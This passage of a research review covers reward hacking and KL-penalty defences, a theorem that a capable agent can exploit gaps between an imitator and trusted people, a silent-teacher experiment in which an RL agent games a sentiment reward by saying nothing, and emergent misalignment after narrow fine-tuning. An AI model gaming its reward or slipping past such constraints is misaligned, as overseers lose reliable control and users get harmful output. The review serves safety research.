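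Agents built on language models fall between these cases. A complete log of an agent's commands and their results still identifies the path it took, but people usually care about the state of a company's files or bank account, which does not identify that path.

### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the theory on insulin control, traffic, a simulated pandemic, a small grid world and chatbot training. In the pandemic, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered. For the chatbot, a reward model with 70 million parameters served as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward.

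They trained policies with KL and χ² penalties on actions and on occupancy, trying a range of weights. The table gives each method's median true reward over five runs at its best weight. Higher is better, and the glucose and traffic figures are in thousands. The occupancy rows compare states and actions together.

| Training | Glucose | Pandemic | Traffic | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
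| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Action KL | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Action χ² | −74.8 | −12.29 | −1.29 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| Occupancy KL | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 | 6.86 | same as action |
| Occupancy χ² | −47.6 | −11.17 | −1.15 | 9.17 | same as action |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 | 8.54 | not tested |

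Without a penalty, training on the proxy made the true reward much worse in every setting. The glucose results fit the theory best. None of the 21 combinations of action penalty and weight had a median better than the base policy's. The weaker penalties did not prevent the hack, and the stronger ones left the controller about as good as before or slightly worse. Training with the occupancy χ² penalty achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward.

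Even this penalty needed careful tuning, since the controller beat the base policy at only three of the seven penalty weights tested. At the strongest weight, the reward fell to −113.3, well below the base policy's, although in theory a stronger penalty should only keep the controller closer to that policy.

In traffic, the action penalties worked well. Action KL achieved about 70 percent of the improvement available from training on the true reward, and occupancy χ² achieved 84 percent. A likely reason is that the traffic hack requires a car to block a ramp by standing still when a human driver would almost always move, so the penalty grows at every step. In the insulin hack, by contrast, each dose looks nearly normal.

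Occupancy penalties were not always better in the traffic environment. When the penalty compared only the states visited, and not the actions taken there, the χ² version scored −2.18, barely above the base policy. The KL version had a good median of −1.34, but its results varied greatly between runs.

In the pandemic simulation, the action penalties made almost no difference. The best penalty, a KL penalty on states alone, reached −10.24. Training on the true reward reached −2.65, so staying close to the base policy prevented the hack but gave up about four-fifths of the possible improvement.

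The chatbot experiment compared only the KL and χ² penalties. Their median results differed only slightly, and the more important difference was that χ² was more reliable. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. With the χ² penalty, the trained model won between 52 and 54 percent of the comparisons in every run. With the KL penalty, the median win rate was 51.5 percent, but one run ended in reward hacking, and its model won only 12 percent.

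The researchers chose the best penalty weight for each method using the true reward, which a real developer could not do. The methods can still be compared, because all of them had this advantage. But the results show what a well-tuned penalty can achieve rather than what a developer should expect.

### Estimating occupancy

An action penalty is easy to compute because a policy's action probabilities are available at every step, but occupancy has to be estimated. To estimate it, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell which of the two policies a given state and action came from. A well-trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancies. Their method, ORPO, subtracts a penalty based on that ratio from the reward.

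The estimate is least reliable in states that the base policy rarely visits, which is where it matters most. To keep training stable, the researchers capped the penalty and discarded the highest and lowest 1 percent of values when estimating χ². But χ² is meant to detect very large ratios, so the theorem's guarantee does not strictly apply to the trained policies.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained with ORPO still visited some states and actions that the reference policy never did. They traced this to too little training of the discriminator, and more training substantially reduced the problem. They found no such visits in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but warn that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

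They also derived a better bound by working out the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. In the earlier example, with r at 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and χ² of 1, this bound raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.375 to 0.46 standard deviations. Policies trained on this worst case did better than ORPO's on the least favorable rewards and remained competitive on the true reward. The method still needs a value for r, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the best one.

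### When no penalty weight works

A more basic objection is that the desired policy may also be far from the reference policy. Suppose the desired policy raises the proxy reward by 2 at a distance of 1 from the reference, and a hack raises it by 10 at a distance of 2. The desired policy scores higher than the reference only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 2, and higher than the hack only if that penalty is above 8. No value meets both conditions, even though the hack is farther from the reference.

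In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) compared three policies in each of four grid worlds: a safe reference policy, a policy that hacked the observed reward, and a policy trained on the true reward. They calculated whether any weight on an occupancy penalty would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. Such a weight existed in only 42 of 160 checks, which covered the four grid worlds, two kinds of divergence and two ways of constructing the policies, with ten runs of each combination.

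The results varied widely between the grid worlds. In one where an agent can take a forbidden shortcut when its supervisor is absent, a suitable weight existed in 40 to 100 percent of runs. In another, the agent should collect diamonds worth 1 point and avoid rocks worth −1, but a switch makes each rock appear to be worth 10. No suitable weight existed in any run of that world.

These checks ranked three finished policies but did not train any policy with the penalty, which might have produced a fourth that improved somewhat on the reference policy without hacking. How well a penalty works also depends on the reference policy. Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable penalty weight in at most 30 percent of runs in their version of the tomato world, while Laidlaw and colleagues' occupancy penalty worked very well in theirs. But Laidlaw and colleagues had made their reference policy by training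 on the true reward and then adding random actions 10 percent of the time, so it was already close to the desired policy. The pandemic results look more like the case that Opryshko and colleagues describe.

Their alternative, which does not use a reference policy, simulates further training with and without each new experience before learning from it. It discards the experience if including it would lead to a policy that scores worse by the system's current estimate of reward. This avoided the hacks in all four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with results close to those of training on the true reward. The method depends on starting data that contains no hacking, and it would not catch a flaw already present in the system's estimate of reward.

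Impact measures are another attempt to measure distance in the world, usually with doing nothing as the baseline. One kind penalizes the agent for making some states harder to reach, so it penalizes breaking a vase that can't be restored. Another penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue other goals. Neither kind needs a trusted policy for comparison, but both can penalize useful work that an occupancy penalty would allow because the reference policy already does it.

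## Staying close to a policy that only imitates a trusted one

A KL penalty keeps a policy close to its reference, so any guarantee it provides depends on how trustworthy that reference is. For a language model, the reference is usually a network that learned to predict human writing, perhaps with some further training. Developers may trust certain people never to do a particular thing, but the penalty compares the model with the network's predictions about people, which can differ from what those people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a sufficiently capable agent could exploit this difference.

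### Why closeness does not carry over

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if one town is within a mile of a second, and the second is within a mile of a third, the first and third are at most two miles apart. Cohen and colleagues show this with coins. Suppose a trusted coin never lands heads, and an imitation of it lands heads 1 percent of the time. The divergence from the trusted coin to the imitation is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A new policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from the imitation but infinite divergence from the trusted coin, because it sometimes produces heads and the trusted coin never does. Making heads rarer shrinks the 0.01 toward zero, but the infinite divergence remains as long as heads is possible.

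Training an imitator on human examples reduces the divergence KL(person‖imitator), which hardly rises when the imitator assigns a little probability to things the person never does. The penalty in reinforcement learning limits KL(policy‖imitator). A safety guarantee would need a limit on KL(policy‖person), which can be large even when the other two are small.

### A perfect predictor with the same problem

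To see whether a better imitator would close the gap, Cohen and colleagues analyze an ideal one, based on Solomonoff induction. This method considers every computer program that could be producing the person's actions. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs start with more weight, and programs gain weight when they predict well. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions. No computer can carry out this method in full, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

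In this setting, trusted people take the first actions, and then the agent takes over for the rest of a single long episode with no resets. The agent maximizes a utility function U, such as the sum of its rewards. The KL limit covers all of the agent's actions, whatever it observes.

Suppose an event E now happens for the first time. The main theorem states that, for any target v below the highest utility the agent could expect, some policy π exceeds the target and satisfies

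KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h))] × ln 2 nats.

Here ξ is the imitator and ξ(h) is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something, and d is a constant for the code that ties everything together. (The paper prints a looser bound, which divides by log 2, but its proof gives this one.)

The proof takes any program in the mixture, such as one that predicts the person very well, and builds a modified copy that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy that beats the target v and follows it. If the added code takes Δ bits, the copy starts with at least 2^−Δ of the original's weight. The two programs make the same predictions until E first happens, so the data up to then cannot have changed their relative weights. The same construction works for every program in the mixture. When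 E happens, the modified programs therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, and the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-maximizing policy gives it. The natural logarithm of the reward-maximizing policy's probability divided by the imitator's is therefore at most Δ × ln 2.

For example, suppose an honest bookkeeper has not received a single invoice in Icelandic in twenty years. The records from those years fit the descriptions "keeps honest books" and "keeps honest books until an invoice arrives in Icelandic, then does whatever earns the most reward" equally well. The imitator can discount the second description only because it is longer.

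If Δ is 100 bits, the switch adds at most 69 nats of KL divergence in total, however long the agent runs afterward. Averaged over a million actions, that is about 0.00007 nats per action. The agent can also copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, which adds no KL divergence, and then use its whole KL allowance.

### How slowly more data helps

The amount of training data affects the bound only indirectly. With more data, more events have already happened, so the simplest event that is still new takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this event's complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The largest safe KL limit therefore also rises extremely slowly.

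The proof uses simple events, such as reaching time step T. Some enormous numbers, like 10¹⁰⁰, have short descriptions, so there is always a simple milestone ahead, though it may be far beyond the life of any real agent. An agent that has to act soon must use the events available to it, but this helps only a little. Describing T takes at most about log₂ T + 2 log₂ log₂ T bits, plus a constant. Going from a million steps of data to a billion adds about 11 bits (less than 8 nats) to this bound. The last term in the theorem can also grow with the history, but only about logarithmically, because v can be chosen to make the product a fairly round number.

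Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem is harder to apply to present systems. It proves that such a policy exists, and an ideal optimizer with a large enough KL allowance would find one at least as good. But ordinary reinforcement learning would never come across a 100-bit switch, because the imitator would make one only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. The risk is therefore mainly from agents that can plan strategies they have never tried.

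The theorem also gives no value for d, which the paper describes as small, with enough code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. If the whole bracket came to 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats. That is large for a short conversation, but an agent averaging 0.01 nats per token would reach it in about 69,000 tokens.

The same reasoning does not imply that the imitator is dangerous by itself. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Its conclusion is consistent with the theorem, since an imitator that gives a disastrous plan a tiny probability will almost never carry it out. The danger comes from adding an optimizer that searches for such plans and makes them likely.

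Replacing KL with another measure, such as total variation distance, could make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any set of outcomes. A limit of 1 percent lets an agent move 1 percent of its probability onto the highest-scoring plan, however unlikely that plan was under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are ones that maximize the flawed utility. This holds even if the reference is the trusted person rather than an imitation.

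### The silent teacher

To see whether anything similar happens in a real language model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text, played the student and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A small sentiment model scored each of the student's completed replies from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the teacher received the score as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

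The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token, as developers commonly do, but found no strength that worked. Weaker penalties were too small to matter once the agent discovered a sufficiently rewarding strategy, and penalties strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. The researchers then built a policy network that takes a total KL budget for the episode as an input and is designed to stay within it. They raised the budget gradually from zero to either 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training.

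With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Rewards add up over the conversation, so many blank exchanges in 256 tokens can earn more than a few cheerful ones. The agent used much of its budget in the first few replies, where silence was unlikely under Mixtral. After several blank turns, Mixtral itself predicted more blank turns, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. The agent also used some of the budget to switch once from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the spacing change and the agent was silent only some of the time, but it still used nearly all its budget trying to stay silent.

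GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7 percent of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7 percent. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3 percent, and the base model's transcripts "more complex/unpredictable" than the 20-nat agent's in 96 percent.

The agent was probably not just copying something that people do. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can be certain to show a behavior only if the reference already shows it in at least one in e¹⁰, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

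This is a plausible guess about the data, but it isn't based on a count. Web text may include blank templates and damaged transcripts, in which one empty turn makes another likely. The calculation also assumes that the agent is always silent, and the 10-nat agent was not. If it fell silent in half its conversations, 10 nats would be enough even if the reference fell silent in only about one in two billion.

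Cohen and colleagues also retrained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets. This halved the average KL per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The 20-nat agent in long conversations had the same average KL as the 10-nat agent in short ones, about 0.04 nats per token, but it gave empty replies more often. Switching to a lasting new behavior adds KL only once, and a longer conversation gives the agent more time to benefit from the switch. For this reason, they advise developers to watch total KL.

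The experiment had only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent had learned to earn much less reward than the others. Discarding it was reasonable for a study of what well-optimized agents do, but the run shows that training did not always find the strategy. All the conversations began from the same opening, and the judge was a weak language model. It is also unsurprising that a teacher who talks was preferred to a silent one, and the failure was rude but harmless.

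More importantly, the experiment tested only part of the theory. It showed that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would be unlikely to follow, while diverging little from the imitator. The theorem is alarming because it says strategies become simple when they maximize reward. The experiment did not show this, since the pattern the agent used was silence, which is simple to describe whatever the reward is.

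### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator and keeping the KL limit. Their imitator, based on a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), underestimates the probability of every action and asks the person what to do when it is unsure.

This imitator ranks its models of the person by weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it. Suppose it keeps three models, which give pressing a button probabilities of 0, 1 and 10 percent. The imitator then never presses the button. It has a 90 percent chance of choosing not to press and a 10 percent chance of asking for help.

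If the correct model of the person is among those it keeps, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. For any policy π, it follows that

KL(π‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π‖person).

A policy within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the person, and it can never do anything the person would have no chance of doing. The cautious imitator blocks anything the person might never do, whereas an ordinary imitator lets the agent do things the person probably wouldn't do but might.

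The probability that the correct model is kept at every step is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. Designers should therefore set α well below w, but they do not know w. A lower α also makes the imitator keep more models, whose predictions differ more often, so it asks for help more often.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If there are |A| possible actions, the expected sum, over all time, of the cube of its probability of asking is at most

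|A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The paper's example is an imitator that learns to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It considers about half a million models of the employee who normally chooses, with α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4 percent of the clients' requests, and no client left. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so it gives very little indication of how much help a real system would need.

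The guarantee also requires that the correct model of the person be among those considered from the start, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call infeasible in many settings. When Cohen and colleagues proposed using the method for large language models, nobody knew how to approximate it for them, so they could not test their remedy. They suggest that a group of separately trained imitators might be a step toward an approximation, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that its members cover all the plausible models of the person.

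### Replies and later work

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one participant objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that if past rewards are a good enough guide to a new situation, past behavior may be too. The first thought rewards could guide us in more new situations than past behavior could, because we can recognize a cure for malaria even if it involves steps no person would have thought of. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this point. They expect their method to allow performance somewhat above the human level, but not the best an AI could achieve.

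Another suggestion in the discussion was to apply the KL penalty at several scales. A transcript of blank replies looks ordinary token by token once the pattern has begun, but a summary of the whole conversation would look odd. Researchers would have to test whether that summary would also have a low probability under the reference model.

Later papers have applied the same caution to the reward. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies optimized against a reward model trained to err on the low side did better without a KL penalty than with one, although they moved far from the reference. With an ordinary reward model, the penalty helped a great deal. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses the lowest of several reward estimates and also keeps a KL penalty. Taking the lowest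 estimate does not protect against an error that all the estimates share.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that can ask a mentor for help when some mistakes are irreversible. It proves that, in general, such an agent must either keep asking forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard sense, both the rate of asking and the additional risk can fall toward zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this with an agent that asks for help unless its situation is close to one it has already asked about.

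*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the imitator's weakness as a safeguard. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. After a new and simple event, it cannot rule out programs in which the world behaves normally until that event and gives −L from then on. These programs keep their weight for the same reason as the modified programs in the earlier proof. If L is a million, a two-in-a-million chance of permanent −L is enough to lower the agent's expected value to −1, and a trusted mentor then takes over.

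Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimizing policy will never be the first to trigger an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), where C is a constant. Each additional bit in E's description therefore requires doubling L, which makes the agent more cautious about everything. The agent also follows a mentor at random times, less and less often, and eventually does at least about as well as the best mentor at almost all times.

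This agent is not computable either. It treats a new cure and a new disaster alike, so if its mentors never achieve an outcome that is simple to describe, the agent cannot achieve it. It might also build a successor without the same restraint, and a mentor who took over afterward might be unable to stop that successor.

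## Experiments on how small a weight change can alter a language model

Researchers have tested the argument from locality on language models by training as few as 13 numbers, by adding random noise to every weight, and by fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad example. These changes often altered behavior a great deal. They were small in some respect, such as their rank or the number of trained values, but they didn't always move the weights a short distance overall. Much of the dispute is now about whether such changes teach a model new behavior or bring out behavior it had already learned.

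### Thirteen trained numbers

Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter, of rank one, has about 3 million trainable numbers in a model with 8 billion weights. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, devised a version called TinyLoRA that can have as few as one. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces in order of size, and keeps only the largest pieces of each weight matrix W (two of them in the main experiments). The new matrix is

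W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ,

where U, Σ and V hold those pieces and each P is a small grid of random numbers that stays fixed. Training adjusts only the v's, and many matrices can use the same ones.

Morris and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that already follows instructions. They trained it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), without a KL penalty, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. Training 13 numbers raised accuracy on held-out problems from 76 to 91 percent, and training 120 raised it to 95 percent. Training on example answers instead reached only 83 percent with 13 numbers and 84 percent with 120.

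They attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. Training on an example answer pushes the model to reproduce every token, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, which indicates whether the answer was correct.

Thirteen numbers in the bfloat16 format take up 26 bytes (208 bits), about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the original weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that training changed the model's style, perhaps by making it write longer solutions.

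Some of the gain may come from format. In a second setup, which the same paper uses for harder problems, the untrained model scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raises this to 91.8 percent. Changing the setup without any training therefore accounts for 12 of the original 15 points. The gain is larger on harder tests. Averaged over six benchmarks, training 13 numbers raises accuracy from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, and training all 7.6 billion weights raises it to 55.2 percent.

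Larger models need fewer trained numbers. On those six benchmarks, training 13 numbers gave the 7-billion-parameter model about two-thirds of the improvement from full training, while training 16 numbers gave the 3-billion-parameter model 29 percent of it. Morris and colleagues expect that a handful of numbers will be enough to train models with trillions of weights for many tasks. But the results cover only mathematics and depend on the model family. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

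Training only a few numbers can still move a model's weights far from their original values. TinyLoRA adapts seven matrices in each of this model's 28 layers, so the 13 numbers act on 196 matrices and can alter nearly every entry in each one. Even a single number that multiplies a fixed pattern across the whole model can move the weights any distance. The count of trained numbers therefore measures how little information it takes to specify the change, not how far the weights move.

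The choice of which parameters to train can also matter a great deal. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) trained 10,000 entries of an ordinary LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with pretraining only, and froze the rest. Reinforcement learning on randomly chosen entries raised GSM8K accuracy only from 9.5 to 9.8 percent. Training entries whose gradients pointed consistently the same way across examples raised it to 64.2 percent, slightly more than training the whole adapter did. Some of that gain probably also comes from learning the answer format, since a model that has never learned to follow instructions often fails to give its answer in the form a grader expects.

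When models were trained on example answers instead of rewards, the choice of which entries to train usually made little difference. Sehanobish and Lovering found that gradients from example answers pointed in similar directions from one step to the next, so training almost any set of entries made progress. Gradients from reinforcement learning were almost perpendicular to one another, and the changes to most entries canceled out, so only entries pushed consistently in one direction made progress. TinyLoRA may avoid this problem because it acts on the strongest pieces of every matrix and started from a model that already solved most of the problems, and so earned frequent rewards.

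### Sparse updates and their effect on outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged. To test whether the few that do change are enough by themselves, they trained two models again from the same starting point and let only those weights move. Each model ended with nearly the same weights as in its first run, with no difference larger than 0.0001, and scored as well as before or better. KL penalties and gradient clipping had little effect on how many weights changed. The biggest factor was training on text similar to what the model itself would write.

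Rounding to bfloat16 makes weight updates look sparser than they are, and in the training runs that *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes, it hides nearly all of the changes. Many training programs keep a float32 copy of the weights, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* explains that tiny changes build up in this copy until they are large enough to show in the rounded version. A single step can therefore look very sparse even when a long run is not. Consistent with this, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the share of unchanged weights falls as training goes on.

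But rounding is not the whole explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that matter most to a matrix's strongest components, and that rounding amplifies this tendency. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (2026) also finds small, sparse changes in another training method, in which a student model writes text and a teacher model scores every token.

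Researchers can pick a useful set of weights before training starts. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, ranked the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model by their diagonal entries in the Fisher information matrix, which measure how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. Training only the top 0.1 percent gave 85 percent of the improvement in mathematics that full training gave, and training the top 5 percent gave 99 percent. Random sets of the same size did much worse, partly because a weight's expected gradient cannot exceed the square root of its Fisher entry times a factor that depends on the training signal, so insensitive weights get only small gradients on average.

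A sparse or short change can thus have a large effect because it falls where the model is sensitive. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured this in released models with a ratio called leverage, which is the KL divergence from a weight change divided by the average divergence from random changes of the same length, calculated for very small steps. The table shows how far each training stage moved the weights, as a share of the weight vector's length, and the leverage of that movement.

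| Stage of training | Distance moved | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Late stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.8–0.95 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the pretrained model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Preference training (DPO) | roughly 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The training stages that move the weights least change the outputs most per unit of movement. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a leverage of 1,000 means that a random change would have to be about 32 times as long as the change made by training to alter the outputs as much. This is the contrast between random and aligned steps from the mathematics of a small step, found here in models that people use.

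In pretraining, by contrast, up to a million steps moved the weights by more than a third of their length, but in a direction that affected ordinary prose no more than a random one would. The estimate of that effect comes from a formula for very small steps, so it cannot give the full effect of a move that long. In most of Shiromani's own runs, leverage also fell as training continued, and the early steps had the largest effect per unit of distance.

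### Random noise in every weight

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that random noise can improve a language model's performance on a task, which would be unexpected if most directions in weight space hardly mattered. They added noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.005 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models and tested hundreds of altered copies of each model. The share of copies that beat the original on a given task rose steadily from the 0.5-billion-parameter model to the largest ones.

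Gan and Isola scored 500 copies on seven tasks covering mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that most of the improved copies were specialists. Copies that improved most at one task often got worse at others, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. They then built a training method that makes up to 5,000 noisy copies, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of problems, and takes a majority vote of their answers. In most tests, this matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation, although it must generate 50 answers to every question. Gan and Isola say part of the gain comes from better formatting.

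These copies are not close to the original in straight-line distance. For a model with 7.6 billion weights, the length of the change is about

0.005 × √(7.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 436,

and with so many independent random amounts, nearly every copy ends up almost exactly that far away. The aligned step in the earlier example, which multiplied the odds of "yes" by 2.7, had a length of only 0.1. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, the noise moves the model by a quarter of the length of its whole list of weights, hundreds of times as far as reinforcement learning does in Shiromani's measurements. The model survives because so little of the noise falls in directions to which it is sensitive.

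A smaller experiment suggests that varied training puts the specialists' different behaviors into the weights, and that noise then selects among them. Gan and Isola trained a network to continue simple curves, such as sine waves, straight lines and sawtooth patterns. After training on the whole mixture, copies with noise added to their weights continued a test line in many different ways, and a few followed it closely. Adding noise to an untrained network barely changed its output. A network trained only on straight lines already continued the test line nearly perfectly, so noise could not improve it.

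Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (October 2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but dispute the explanation. They left the weights unchanged and gave each candidate its own list of random bonuses and penalties, one for every token in the vocabulary, which they added to the model's output scores at every step. Selection and voting worked as before. With the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent when they added noise to the weights. When they followed Gan and Isola's procedure more closely, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 pairings of model and task, and each was better in three of the other six.

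Voting accounts for much of the improvement. A majority vote over answers sampled at random from the unaltered model reached 77.7 percent on MATH-500 without any selection of candidates. Selection mattered more for weaker models because it removed candidates that usually answered badly. Averaging the candidates' weights into a single model produced scores close to the original model's.

Dufour and colleagues show that the gains are not evidence of useful structure near the pretrained weights, though they do not rule such structure out. Their result also makes it less plausible that the noise itself adds any skill, since a random list of preferred words contains no mathematical knowledge.

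Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, propose an explanation of when random noise can produce a specialist. They trained LoRA adapters on 18 models and 26 benchmarks, and split each adapter's effect into a part that was the same for every input and a part that varied with the input. The constant part alone kept about 85 percent of the gain. When they trained only a constant part, using one list of numbers per layer, average accuracy on 17 tasks was 74.6 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for LoRA and 62.0 percent for the unadapted models.

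Next they varied the push to see how exact it had to be. For a typical behavior, at least 90 percent of the gain survived when they scaled the push to between 0.80 and 1.34 times its trained size, or turned it by up to 34 degrees. Some behaviors allowed much more variation than others. When Gröger and colleagues repeated the random search, they found specialists for 17 percent of the model–behavior pairs in the quarter with the most room for error, and for none in the quarter with the least. On this account, noise works when it happens to push the model into a region wide enough to hit by chance. This can only be part of the explanation, since the search usually failed even in the quarter with the most room.

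### Emergent misalignment

The experiments described so far made models better at useful tasks. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a narrow change could also make a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists examples of such answers, including telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money, and calling for the eradication of humanity.

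The test that Betley and colleagues introduced has become standard. Researchers ask a model eight harmless, open-ended questions many times, and a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment but above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers to these questions about 20 percent of the time, and the original model almost never did. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in the training examples requested it for a security class. The apparent intent behind the code therefore mattered as well as the code itself.

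Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. They replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned, and 99 percent were coherent. The effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. In a 14-billion-parameter model, a single rank-one adapter was enough. Such an adapter has only about 19,000 numbers, even for one of the model's largest matrices.

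The rank-one result shows that adding one direction to one matrix can make a model behave badly across many subjects. Like the 13-parameter result, it is easy to misread. A change of the lowest possible rank can still be large in magnitude, because the usual recipe multiplies the adapter's contribution by a scaling factor of 256.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in the same 14-billion-parameter model by training adapters of rank 1 and rank 32 on risky financial advice. The fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but on a standard test, they were not much more willing to help with harmful requests.

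Domingues and colleagues ran the most controlled comparison, using eight open models and 13 training datasets. Their 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and they excluded items on the same subject as the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in misconduct, so the bad answers caused the increase, not fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly equal overall rates of misconduct could still misbehave in very different ways. The main limitation is that they trained each model only once on each dataset, so some differences between models may be due to chance.

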